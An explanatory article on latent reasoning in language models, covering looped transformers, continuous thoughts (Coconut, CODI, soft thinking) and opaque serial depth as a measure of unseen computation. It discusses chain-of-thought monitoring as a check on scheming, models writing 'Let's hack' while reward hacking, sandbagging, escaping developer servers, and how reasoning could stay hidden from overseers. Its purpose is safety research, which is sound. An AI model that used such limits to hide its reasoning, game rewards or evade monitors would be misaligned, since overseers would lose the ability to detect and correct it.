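# Latent reasoning, looped transformers and whether AI models must write down their plans

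## Why would a language model have to write down a long plan?

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model does in its internal numerical states rather than in text. Standard language models can do only a little of it, because they run a fixed number of computing steps to produce each word or part of a word. To reason for longer, they have to write down intermediate steps and build on them. People can read that text, so AI safety researchers have argued that a model could not work out a long, deceptive plan unseen.

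Several newer designs weaken the limit. Looped transformers run some of their layers more than once before producing a word. Other models take one of their internal states as the next input instead of a word. The press calls an extreme form of this internal reasoning "neuralese". The subject reached a wider public in September 2026, when the news outlet *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built its Astra model as a looped transformer. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed among safety researchers.

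### Tokens, layers and the way back down

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) define its parts formally in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The model first turns each input token into a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state, which then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

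In attention, the layer computes three more lists from each hidden state, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. Since later tokens don't affect the computation for earlier ones, the earlier tokens' keys and values never change, so software stores them for reuse in a KV cache.

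The cache gives a model access to much of its earlier work, but only layer by layer. Layer 31 can read what the first 30 layers produced for earlier tokens, but it can't send that information to layer 1. Within the model, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, never down.

Information can get from a model's later layers back to its earlier ones only as text. Once the model has picked a token, that token joins the input, and the next forward pass processes it from the first layer up. A chain of thought is text the model writes this way to work through a problem before answering. Each token carries much less information than a hidden state. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) specifies an example model whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers each, while a token is a single choice from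 a vocabulary of 151,936.

### Following fifty links

Imagine a room of numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. The task is to start at box 1, follow 50 links from box to box, and report the number reached. Computer scientists call this pointer chasing. If *q*(*i*) is the number in box *i*, the answer is *q* applied 50 times to 1. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives the straightforward chain-of-thought solution, which looks up *q*(1), then *q*(*q*(1)), and so on, one link per written step. Suppose also that nobody can see into a box before reaching it, and that the model has enough layers to follow three links in one forward pass.

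If the model has to answer at once, it gets from box 1 to, say, box 17 before it runs out of layers, and it can only guess the rest. If it is allowed to write, it writes "17". The next pass starts from 17 at the first layer, follows three more links and writes "62". Sixteen passes cover 48 links and a seventeenth covers the last two. The notes also leave a partial record, which shows a reader every third box. A model that could follow six links per pass would need nine notes, so its record would show fewer boxes. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point: if each written step covers two links instead of one, the same number of steps can in principle cover double the reasoning.

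The notes have to contain the result. If the model wrote "um" seventeen times instead, it could still read the cache at each new token, but "box 17" would be available only near the top of the stack, where no layers remain to use it.

More parallel computation does not obviously help either. Fifty assistants cannot open the boxes faster than one, because each has no box to go to until the one before has finished. Similarly, widening a layer adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, where a solver can fill many blanks independently. A shallow network can sometimes make up for missing depth with width, but the width may have to grow exponentially.

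It matters that the boxes are closed, because a transformer can follow a chain of open boxes in far fewer rounds than the chain has links. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that about log *k* layers are enough to follow *k* links when all the links are in the input from the start. The transformer does this by doubling. It works out, for every box at once, where that box leads after two links, then after four, then eight. Six doublings cover 64 links, so an open chain of 50 takes only about six rounds. Transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained on the task showed the same depth threshold.

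Doubling doesn't work when each link has to be computed from the previous result and there are too many possible results to prepare for. One such task is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Li and colleagues trained transformers on this and two other tasks that theorists believe are inherently serial. With a chain of thought, the models succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold, but without one they needed very many layers or failed altogether. For comparison, the researchers also tested modular addition, which can be split into parallel parts, and a single layer was enough for its simplest case.

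Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes *T* intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but substantially more on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. Roughly, a model with *L* layers can perform *L* serial steps without writing and up to *L* × *T* if it writes *T* tokens. The blog post *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* notes that this overstates the gain because most tokens carry nothing useful, but if one in ten does, 4,000 tokens still multiply the number of serial steps by 400.

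Some of this rests on conjecture. Almost every complexity theorist believes that certain problems can't be solved by any parallel shortcut, but nobody has proved it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports evidence that following more links takes more layers, but notes that a general proof for ordinary multi-layer transformers is still missing. The results also concern worst cases. Liu and colleagues grant that a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

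Real models manage close to three links per pass. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, where the model must recall 86 before it can get to radon. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of two-link questions and 34% of three-link questions right. On four links, every model tested was at or near chance. Models did better when they had to recall several separate facts and add them up, since the recall can happen in parallel. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tried 24 prompts on newer models and put GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly two to three links and GPT-6 Astra at four to five, which is still far below fifty.

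### Having to write, and tending to

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases a safety argument on this limit. The paper has some forty authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It argues that hard tasks require working memory to store and use intermediate results, and that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as that memory once the reasoning gets long enough. An overseer who reads the chain of thought therefore has a chance of catching a model that is about to misbehave.

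The paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, necessity, is that a model can't do some tasks without writing its reasoning down. The second, propensity, is that a model tends to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to. For example, a model has to write down its reasoning to follow fifty links. It can follow two links and answer straight away, but it may well mention the middle box anyway.

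Evidence that models tend to write down their plans doesn't show that they need to. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought, and monitors have caught them that way, but a short hack may not have needed any writing. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the monitoring success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters because training that penalises long chains of thought might remove the propensity, and so might a model's awareness that someone is reading. Neither removes the necessity as long as the task exceeds what the model can do in its hidden states. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought, which is some support for relying on necessity.

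Korbak and colleagues add the condition that people can by default understand what the model writes, since an overseer can't use writing they don't understand. They argue that current models meet this condition because they learn from enormous amounts of human text and continue to use words much as people do, but warn that this may change.

### The step to scheming

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend while appearing to comply. One argument is that the text bottleneck could expose scheming, because deceiving a developer over a long period seems to need long planning, long planning seems to need many serial steps, and a transformer can take that many steps only by writing text that people could read. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, an early statement of this argument, supposes that the models inside the first AI systems able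 to do all cognitive work will have fewer than 2,000 layers, and that no effective plan to defeat humanity fits into 2,000 serial steps. For comparison, the post estimates that a person who spends minutes on a complex deceptive plan takes more than 100,000 steps, since a neuron needs about a millisecond to fire. These are guesses, and the post gives the whole set of hypotheses a probability of around 20%, assuming that such systems arrive before 2030.

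The argument needs all of the following premises.

1. The dangerous behaviour requires planning at the time. A model could instead have picked up a habit in training that does the same damage without a plan. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* thinks this unlikely for a takeover, since training would not reward the opening moves of one, but allows that a model with extreme skill at hacking might get by on simple heuristics. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning at all.

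2. Planning of this kind takes many serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a result about Markov decision processes, a mathematical model of choosing one action after another under uncertainty: if widely held conjectures are right, shallow circuits cannot solve the planning problem in general. A rough plan in a familiar situation might need much less. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, takes zero to three links, and that escaping from the developer's servers takes a lot.

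3. A single forward pass supplies too few steps. This depends on the model, and the counts of links above show it changing from one generation to the next.

4. Late results return to the early layers only as text. For ordinary transformers this is a fact about the wiring. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that it may fail for looped models that share their cache in certain ways.

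5. The text gives the plan away. Necessity guarantees that some of the reasoning appears in writing, which is less than this premise asks for. In the example of the boxes, the notes show where the model has got to and say nothing about why it is going there. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought could hold only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states, and that heavier reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results) could pull the writing away from ordinary language.

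How much planning a deception takes depends on the task, not on the model's architecture. A new architecture can change how many steps fit into a pass and how results get back to the first layer. A looped transformer fits more steps into each pass. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts takes its hidden states back as input in place of tokens, so it no longer needs text to return results to the first layer. Either kind of model might still write its plans down, but the more it can do without writing, the more an overseer has to rely solely on its propensity to write them down. Determining how much more requires a measure of the longest chain of computation between two readable steps, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call opaque serial depth.

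## How is unseen serial computation measured?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure unseen serial computation by circuit depth, which complexity theorists have studied for decades. They decided against the more obvious measure, the number of layers a model runs between one token and the next, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. An engineer might or might not count a normalisation step, which rescales a hidden state, and an attention layer contains a longer sequence of operations than a simple multiplication by weights.

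### Circuit depth

A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations called gates. Each gate takes its inputs from the original data or from other gates, and the connections never form a loop. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would measure how long the computation takes, since each gate can run as soon as the gates that feed it have finished.

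If each gate can add only two numbers, summing eight numbers takes seven gates but has a depth of only three. Four gates add the numbers in pairs, two gates add those results, and one gate adds the last two. A sum of *n* numbers has a depth of log2 *n*, rounded up, so a sum of a thousand numbers has a depth of ten. Neural networks consist largely of long sums, so logarithms appear in all the formulas below.

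Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number, as long as the function is smooth or made of smooth pieces. They define the depth of a network as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function, so it doesn't depend on how the code is written.

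The definition also has to limit the size of the circuit. Without a limit, a circuit could look up a stored right answer for every possible input, and its depth would depend only on the size of the input, however long the network computes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore consider only circuits whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's number of parameters (the numbers it learns in training).

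Finding the smallest depth would mean searching through all the circuits that compute the function, which is not feasible. An upper bound is much easier to get, since the depth of any such circuit is an upper bound and the network's own code describes one of these circuits.

### From circuit depth to opaque serial depth

A model that writes a thousand tokens runs a thousand forward passes, and each pass takes in the tokens from the passes before it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole run as one circuit that contains a thousand copies of the model. They mark certain points in this circuit as interpretable, meaning a person can understand the information there. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points that doesn't pass through another marked point.

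If tokens count as interpretable, every path ends when it reaches a token. The opaque serial depth of the whole run is then the depth of its deepest single pass, however many tokens the model writes. In the box example, each box number the model writes down ends one path and starts a new one.

The procedure computes a bound by working backwards from one marked point until it reaches another. At each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the largest depth among its inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network with one input number, one output number and two hidden layers of four units each. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

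- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the single input by a weight (depth 1) and applies ReLU (depth 1). The four units work side by side, so the layer adds 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products (2) and applies ReLU (1). The layer adds 4.
- The output unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which adds 3.

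The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, but this is only an upper bound. The network's true depth is 1, because it has only one input and its output is a function of that number made up of straight pieces, which counts as a single gate under the rules. A language model takes in thousands of numbers, so this particular shortcut is not available, but its computed depth is still an upper bound, and it may do much less serial computation.

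Brown-Cohen and colleagues then applied the procedure by hand to Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The smallest, with one billion parameters, has 26 layers and hidden states of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole context of up to 32,768 tokens, which raises the depth of each to 181. The layers therefore have a combined depth of 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442. Converting the input token into a hidden state and the last hidden state into a prediction adds 48, for a total of 4,490.

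| Model | Layers | Upper bound, by hand | Upper bound, by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The last column comes from a free program by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that reads a network's code and adds up the depths. It takes seconds, while the hand calculation takes hours, but its results are about 28% higher because it misses simplifications. For example, it counts adding a constant as a separate step even when the constant could be included in an existing sum.

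The program gives a depth of only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token, in this case 8 out of 64. The model uses only 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token. That is close to the size of Gemma 3 12B, but the depth is little more than a third of Gemma's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth than ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token. However, their example also has 20 fewer layers than Gemma 3 12B, and they computed its depth for a text of only 512 tokens, so the experts may not account for all of the difference.

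### How depth grows in different designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how depth grows in designs that nobody has built at full scale. Their formulas use the number of layers *L*, the number of tokens *T*, the width *D* (how many numbers a hidden state contains) and the number of chain-of-thought steps *T*cot. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they are useful for comparing designs but don't give the depth of any one model.

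| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like |
|---|---|
| Transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Continuous thoughts | *L* · *T*cot(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Opaque persistent memory | no bound |

In a transformer, a path passes through each of the *L* layers once and ends at a token. In each layer, sums over the width of the hidden state add log *D* to the path's depth, and attention's sum over all earlier tokens adds log *T*. A context a thousand times longer therefore adds only about ten to the depth of each attention sum.

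A recurrent network carries a state from each token to the next and updates it at each step, so a path of computation can go across the tokens as well as up through the layers. With *L* layers and *T* tokens, a path has at most *L* + *T* steps, each involving sums over the network's width. With 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, nearly all the depth comes from the tokens.

With continuous thoughts, the path goes through all *L* layers and returns to the first layer for each new thought, so the number of layers is multiplied by the number of thoughts. The formula assumes that people can't read the thoughts, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether that is true.

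An opaque persistent memory stores hidden states that the model can read back in later sessions. Each session can start from the previous session's stored result, continue the computation and store the new result. The path of serial computation can therefore run through every session, so no formula in *L*, *T* and *D* can limit its length. The number of times the model writes to its memory would give a limit, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that limit would probably be too high to reassure anyone.

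### What complexity theory adds

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems behind the idea that low depth rules out some kinds of reasoning. These theorems classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. The gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs at once, so a sum over the whole input counts as a few steps rather than log2 *n*.

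A transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately can solve only problems in the class AC0 if it stores its numbers to a fixed precision, and only problems in the class TC0 if the precision may grow with the logarithm of the input length. AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the circuit's depth is the same for every input length and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The proofs construct a small circuit for each part of a layer and stack these circuits, so the depth of the stack is fixed because the number of layers is.

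Some simple tasks probably lie outside TC0, such as working out where five objects end up after a long list of rearrangements. When Li and colleagues trained transformers to do this without a chain of thought, the models were right about 20% of the time in most settings, the same as guessing among five positions. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each step solved the task.

Li and colleagues also explain why a chain of thought adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. So few chains are possible at that length that a circuit could work through all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* proves that a chain as long as the input lets a transformer imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such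 a machine can track the five objects. If the chain's length can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In Li and colleagues' proof, the transformer simulates a circuit by writing the output of one gate at each step, which resets the depth of that output to zero. Steps in hidden states can also extend a model's computational power, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof of this for looped transformers.

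Planning is the part of the theory closest to the argument about scheming. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves the result mentioned earlier, that finding the best action for every situation in a Markov decision process is complete for P. This means that every other problem in P can be translated into this one. A low-depth method for planning would therefore yield low-depth methods for everything in P, which theorists consider very unlikely.

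However, the same work shows that parallel algorithms can find the best plan very fast if every action has a certain outcome. Planning is harder when outcomes are uncertain, and harder still when the planner can't tell which situation it is in. That last version is complete for PSPACE, a class of problems that theorists believe extends well beyond P. A model deceiving its developer would plausibly face both kinds of uncertainty, since it would have to guess how people will react and what they already know. But a short plan with predictable results may need little serial depth.

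These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without end while the number of layers stays fixed, so they don't give a limit for any particular model. For example, we can't use them to work out whether a 60-layer model loses track of the five objects after 10 rearrangements or after 1,000. They cover only worst cases, and they concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may never find. Several of the proofs also use a simplified form of attention that developers don't use. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results to real trained models a central challenge. They also note that nobody has proved that TC0 and P are different classes. If they are the same, the supposed limits on planning at low depth would disappear.

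The Gemma figures describe particular models, but no theorem connects a depth of 4,490 to specific tasks that Gemma 3 1B can't do in one pass.

### Redwood's rule for what counts as readable

Opaque serial depth depends on which points in a model's computation count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that decision to whoever uses the measure. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point. They also suggest considering how training shaped that information, because text is more likely to be understandable if training mainly rewarded the model for imitating human writing. By either test, interpretability is a matter of degree.

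In September 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a stricter rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the fuller version. An output counts as a readable step only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The model learned to produce ordinary text, code, images or similar material at that point during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to imitate material that people can understand.
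- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with a plain function such as marking the end of a text. This excludes continuous thoughts, invented symbols and blends of several tokens.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for something else, such as its own hidden states.

Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A developer can calculate it before training starts, because it depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how they plan to run the model.

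They also changed the rules for circuits so that a gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and a circuit may have up to 10^26 gates. The fixed limit replaces the original requirement of growth "no faster than a fixed power", which has no clear meaning for a single network. A single gate can now multiply two numbers by their weights, add the products and apply ReLU, which takes three levels under the older rules. Under the new rules, Gemma 3 1B has an NLS depth of at most 1,954, compared with the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated under the older ones.

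For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues offer a rule of thumb, in which the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log2 width⌉ + ⌈log2 context⌉ + 17)

Each layer contains five long sums. The length of four of them depends on the width, and the fifth is taken over the tokens in the context. The 17 covers shorter sums and single operations. The rule assumes that attention covers the whole context and that the feed-forward blocks are four times as wide as the hidden state.

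Consider a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2 to the power of 13, the first term is 4 × 13 = 52. Since 131,072 is 2 to the power of 17, the second is 17. Each layer has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the context adds 60, doubling the width adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

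These units are much smaller than a step of reasoning. Most of the 5,160 levels are rounds of addition inside a layer, and the models described earlier managed only two to five links in a whole pass. The 2,000 serial steps in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* were layers, so at 86 levels per layer they would correspond to an NLS depth of 172,000.

For a model that reasons in text, a whole run has the same NLS depth as one pass at full context. This is still true if the model summarises its work in text, keeps written notes or exchanges written messages with other models. If the model in the example instead produced 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row, its depth would be 1,000 times as high, or 5.16 million. A looped transformer falls in between. Running all its layers *k* times multiplies the depth by *k*, or by far more if the loops share their cache in certain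 ways.

A recurrent model can have less depth than the growth formula suggests. Mamba carries a running state from token to token, but the same result can be computed mostly in parallel. Because depth depends on the function computed, however it is implemented, Sheffield and colleagues rate Mamba only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

### How deep are current models?

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000. Developers of closed models don't publish enough to calculate their models' NLS depth, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any exceeded 34,000.

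Depth has also grown slowly. Across open models, it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. Under a widely used rule for allocating training compute efficiently, that number should grow with the square root of training compute, so depth would grow with the eighth root of training compute. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which implies that depth grows about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. This estimate extrapolates from open models, and developers may find it worthwhile to add layers faster.

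Developers have instead obtained more serial computation by letting models write more. This doesn't increase opaque serial depth as long as the text counts as readable. A change of architecture could end this pattern, since running the layers twice would immediately add as much depth as three or four years of ordinary growth.

### What the measure misses

The decision about what is readable can matter more than everything else in the calculation. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, computed the depth of a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps. If nobody can read what it passes from one step to the next, its depth is at most 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If people can read it, the bound falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times as high as the ordinary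 model's 21,235. (These figures come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program, so they don't conflict with Redwood's limit of 17,000.)

Not everyone would settle such cases the way Redwood's rule does. The rule classes DiffusionGemma as deep because the model passes on continuous states as well as tokens, but Engels and colleagues argue that they can often work out what those states contain. Researchers also disagree about models that feed back a blend of several likely tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people could still interpret such blends, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque, because pre-training included no blends and ordinary language has nothing like them.

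The rule also doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the text. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because developers can't know before training how clear the text will remain, and because requiring clear text would encourage them to train the chain of thought to look like good English, which could make it a less accurate record of the reasoning. Low NLS depth therefore guarantees only that long reasoning goes through tokens, and is no evidence that an overseer can follow them.

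Some operations add a lot of depth without adding much ability to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, runs a repeated normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200, which is the largest part of the model's depth. Each run takes in just 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't contain any planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition and would let developers exclude such operations if they can justify it. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is a harder case because its extra depth comes from a form of attention that does use learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers.

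Depth also does not measure the total amount of hidden computation. A group of models that exchange hidden states could do far more unseen work than a single model, even if the longest path were the same length. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the largest amount of computation that any set of models performs together without readable text in between.

Two models of equal depth can differ in how much they work out before writing anything. A developer can train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in a single pass, which leaves the overseer fewer steps to read but doesn't change the architecture or its depth. Only tests of what a model can do without writing will detect this difference, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend using them alongside depth. Failures on these tests can be hard to interpret, because a model may fail when it can't do the task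 or when it didn't try.

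## How does reasoning in continuous thoughts work, and what has it achieved?

When a model reasons in continuous thoughts, its last hidden state becomes its next input in place of a token. Current work on this approach goes back to Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which researchers at Meta introduced in December 2024 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024). They tested it only on a very small model, but most later papers build on it or use it as a comparison.

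### Coconut

Coconut switches between writing text and reasoning in hidden states. A special token after the question starts the latent mode. In this mode, the model feeds the last layer's hidden state from each forward pass back in at the next position, in place of a token's embedding (the list of numbers into which a model first converts a token). After a set number of these continuous thoughts, another special token switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer.

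In the boxes example, a model with continuous thoughts can send the hidden state that contains the 17 straight back to the first layer, without writing "17", and follow three more links.

Training such a model is harder than running it, because nobody knows what a good continuous thought looks like, so the training data can't include examples. Hao and colleagues start with problems that have written solutions and remove the writing in stages. Suppose a solution has three steps. The model first learns to write all three and then the answer. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the other two steps and the answer. Then four thoughts replace the first two steps, and so on until the model writes only the answer. Training penalises mistakes only in the remaining text, so the thoughts don't have to encode the steps they replaced, as long as they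 help the model predict that text.

The base model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Hao and colleagues trained it on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. In the final stage of training, the model used six thoughts per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Coconut, for ordinary training, and for versions of Coconut with a part missing.

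| Training method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Thoughts, but no stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning in maths and almost twenty points higher on ProsQA. However, the continuous thoughts explain very little of the ProsQA gain. A model that went through the same training stages without any thoughts scored 95.5%, so most of the gain came from gradually removing the written steps. The thoughts mattered more in maths, where they added ten points over pause tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in but carry nothing from the last layer back to the first.

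These chains were short. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so one pass to read the end of the question and six for the thoughts add up to about 84 layers in sequence. By comparison, Gemma 3 27B runs through 62 layers in a single pass.

### Following several routes at once

Hao and colleagues also claim that a hidden state in Coconut might represent several candidate steps together, whereas a written step has to name one. The model could then do something like a breadth-first search, which explores all the options at one distance from the start before going further.

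One ProsQA puzzle describes a network of invented categories and asks which of two distant categories Alex belongs to. Alex links to four categories, "lempus", "sterpus", "zhorpus" and "grimpus", and each of these leads to others. A model that reasons in writing picks one, say lempus, and continues from there. If lempus leads to a dead end, the model often invents a link that isn't in the puzzle. A breadth-first search would keep all four, move on to everything they lead to, and drop the branches that can't reach either target.

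To see how much weight the model gave each candidate, Hao and colleagues switched it back to text early and recorded the probability of each category it might name. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two, the highest was 0.87 for rorpus, which is reached through grimpus, so the first thought had evidently not committed the model to lempus. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

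This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model that is unsure of its next word spreads its probability over several words, whether or not it is exploring each one. ProsQA also states every link in the question, and a model can handle them with parallel shortcuts inside a single pass. That may be why the models without continuous thoughts did so well. Hao and colleagues cite later theoretical work in which continuous thoughts can hold several paths at once and solve certain tasks more efficiently, but that work is about what such a model could do, and trained models may work differently.

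### A written-reasoning teacher

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's weakness in maths to its staged training. If the model fails to learn a good thought at one stage, or later forgets it, the error carries over into the following stages. CODI's method uses a single stage, in which the same model acts as both teacher and student.

The teacher gets the question with a correct written solution and learns to produce both the solution and the answer. The student gets only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. Both answers come after the words "The answer is:". By the time the teacher reaches the colon, attention has collected information from the whole written solution, so its hidden states there show where successful reasoning should end up. Training pushes the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's, in every layer. The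 quantity to minimise is

*L* = α*L*teacher + β*L*student + γ*L*KD

*L*teacher and *L*student measure errors in the text that each role produces, and *L*KD is the average difference between their hidden states at the colon. The weights α, β and γ set how much each of the three counts. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's solution because the model might otherwise just copy the result from it.

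With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8k, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning. The gap was wider with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 55.6% with continuous thoughts and 61.6% with written reasoning. Both models were trained on solutions reduced to equations. When the solutions contained full sentences, the Llama model scored 49.7% with continuous thoughts and 54.1% with written reasoning.

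### Soft thinking

Feeding raw hidden states back in as inputs is harder in larger models. Small models commonly use the same weights to convert tokens into embeddings and to convert the last hidden state into a prediction, so their hidden states resemble embeddings. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with more than about seven billion parameters usually have separate weights for the two jobs, and that the gap between hidden states and embeddings is hard to close even with long retraining.

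Soft thinking avoids the problem by feeding back a mixture of ordinary word embeddings. If the model gives token *k* a probability of *p*k, and that token's embedding is *e*k, the next input is

*p*1*e*1 + *p*2*e*2 + *p*3*e*3 + …

In soft thinking, a model that assigns a 60% probability to "add" and 40% to "multiply" receives as its next input 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times that of "multiply". The method requires no training. Zhang, He and colleagues report that it raised the average score of QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, from 83.8% to 86.3% on four maths and science tests, while using 11.6% fewer tokens.

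In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the same software on three 32B models and eight tests and got the opposite result, with soft thinking scoring two to six points below ordinary written reasoning on average. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests being small. On the AIME 2024 maths contest, which has thirty problems, soft thinking with QwQ-32B scored 83.3% in one paper and 76.7% in the other, a difference of two problems.

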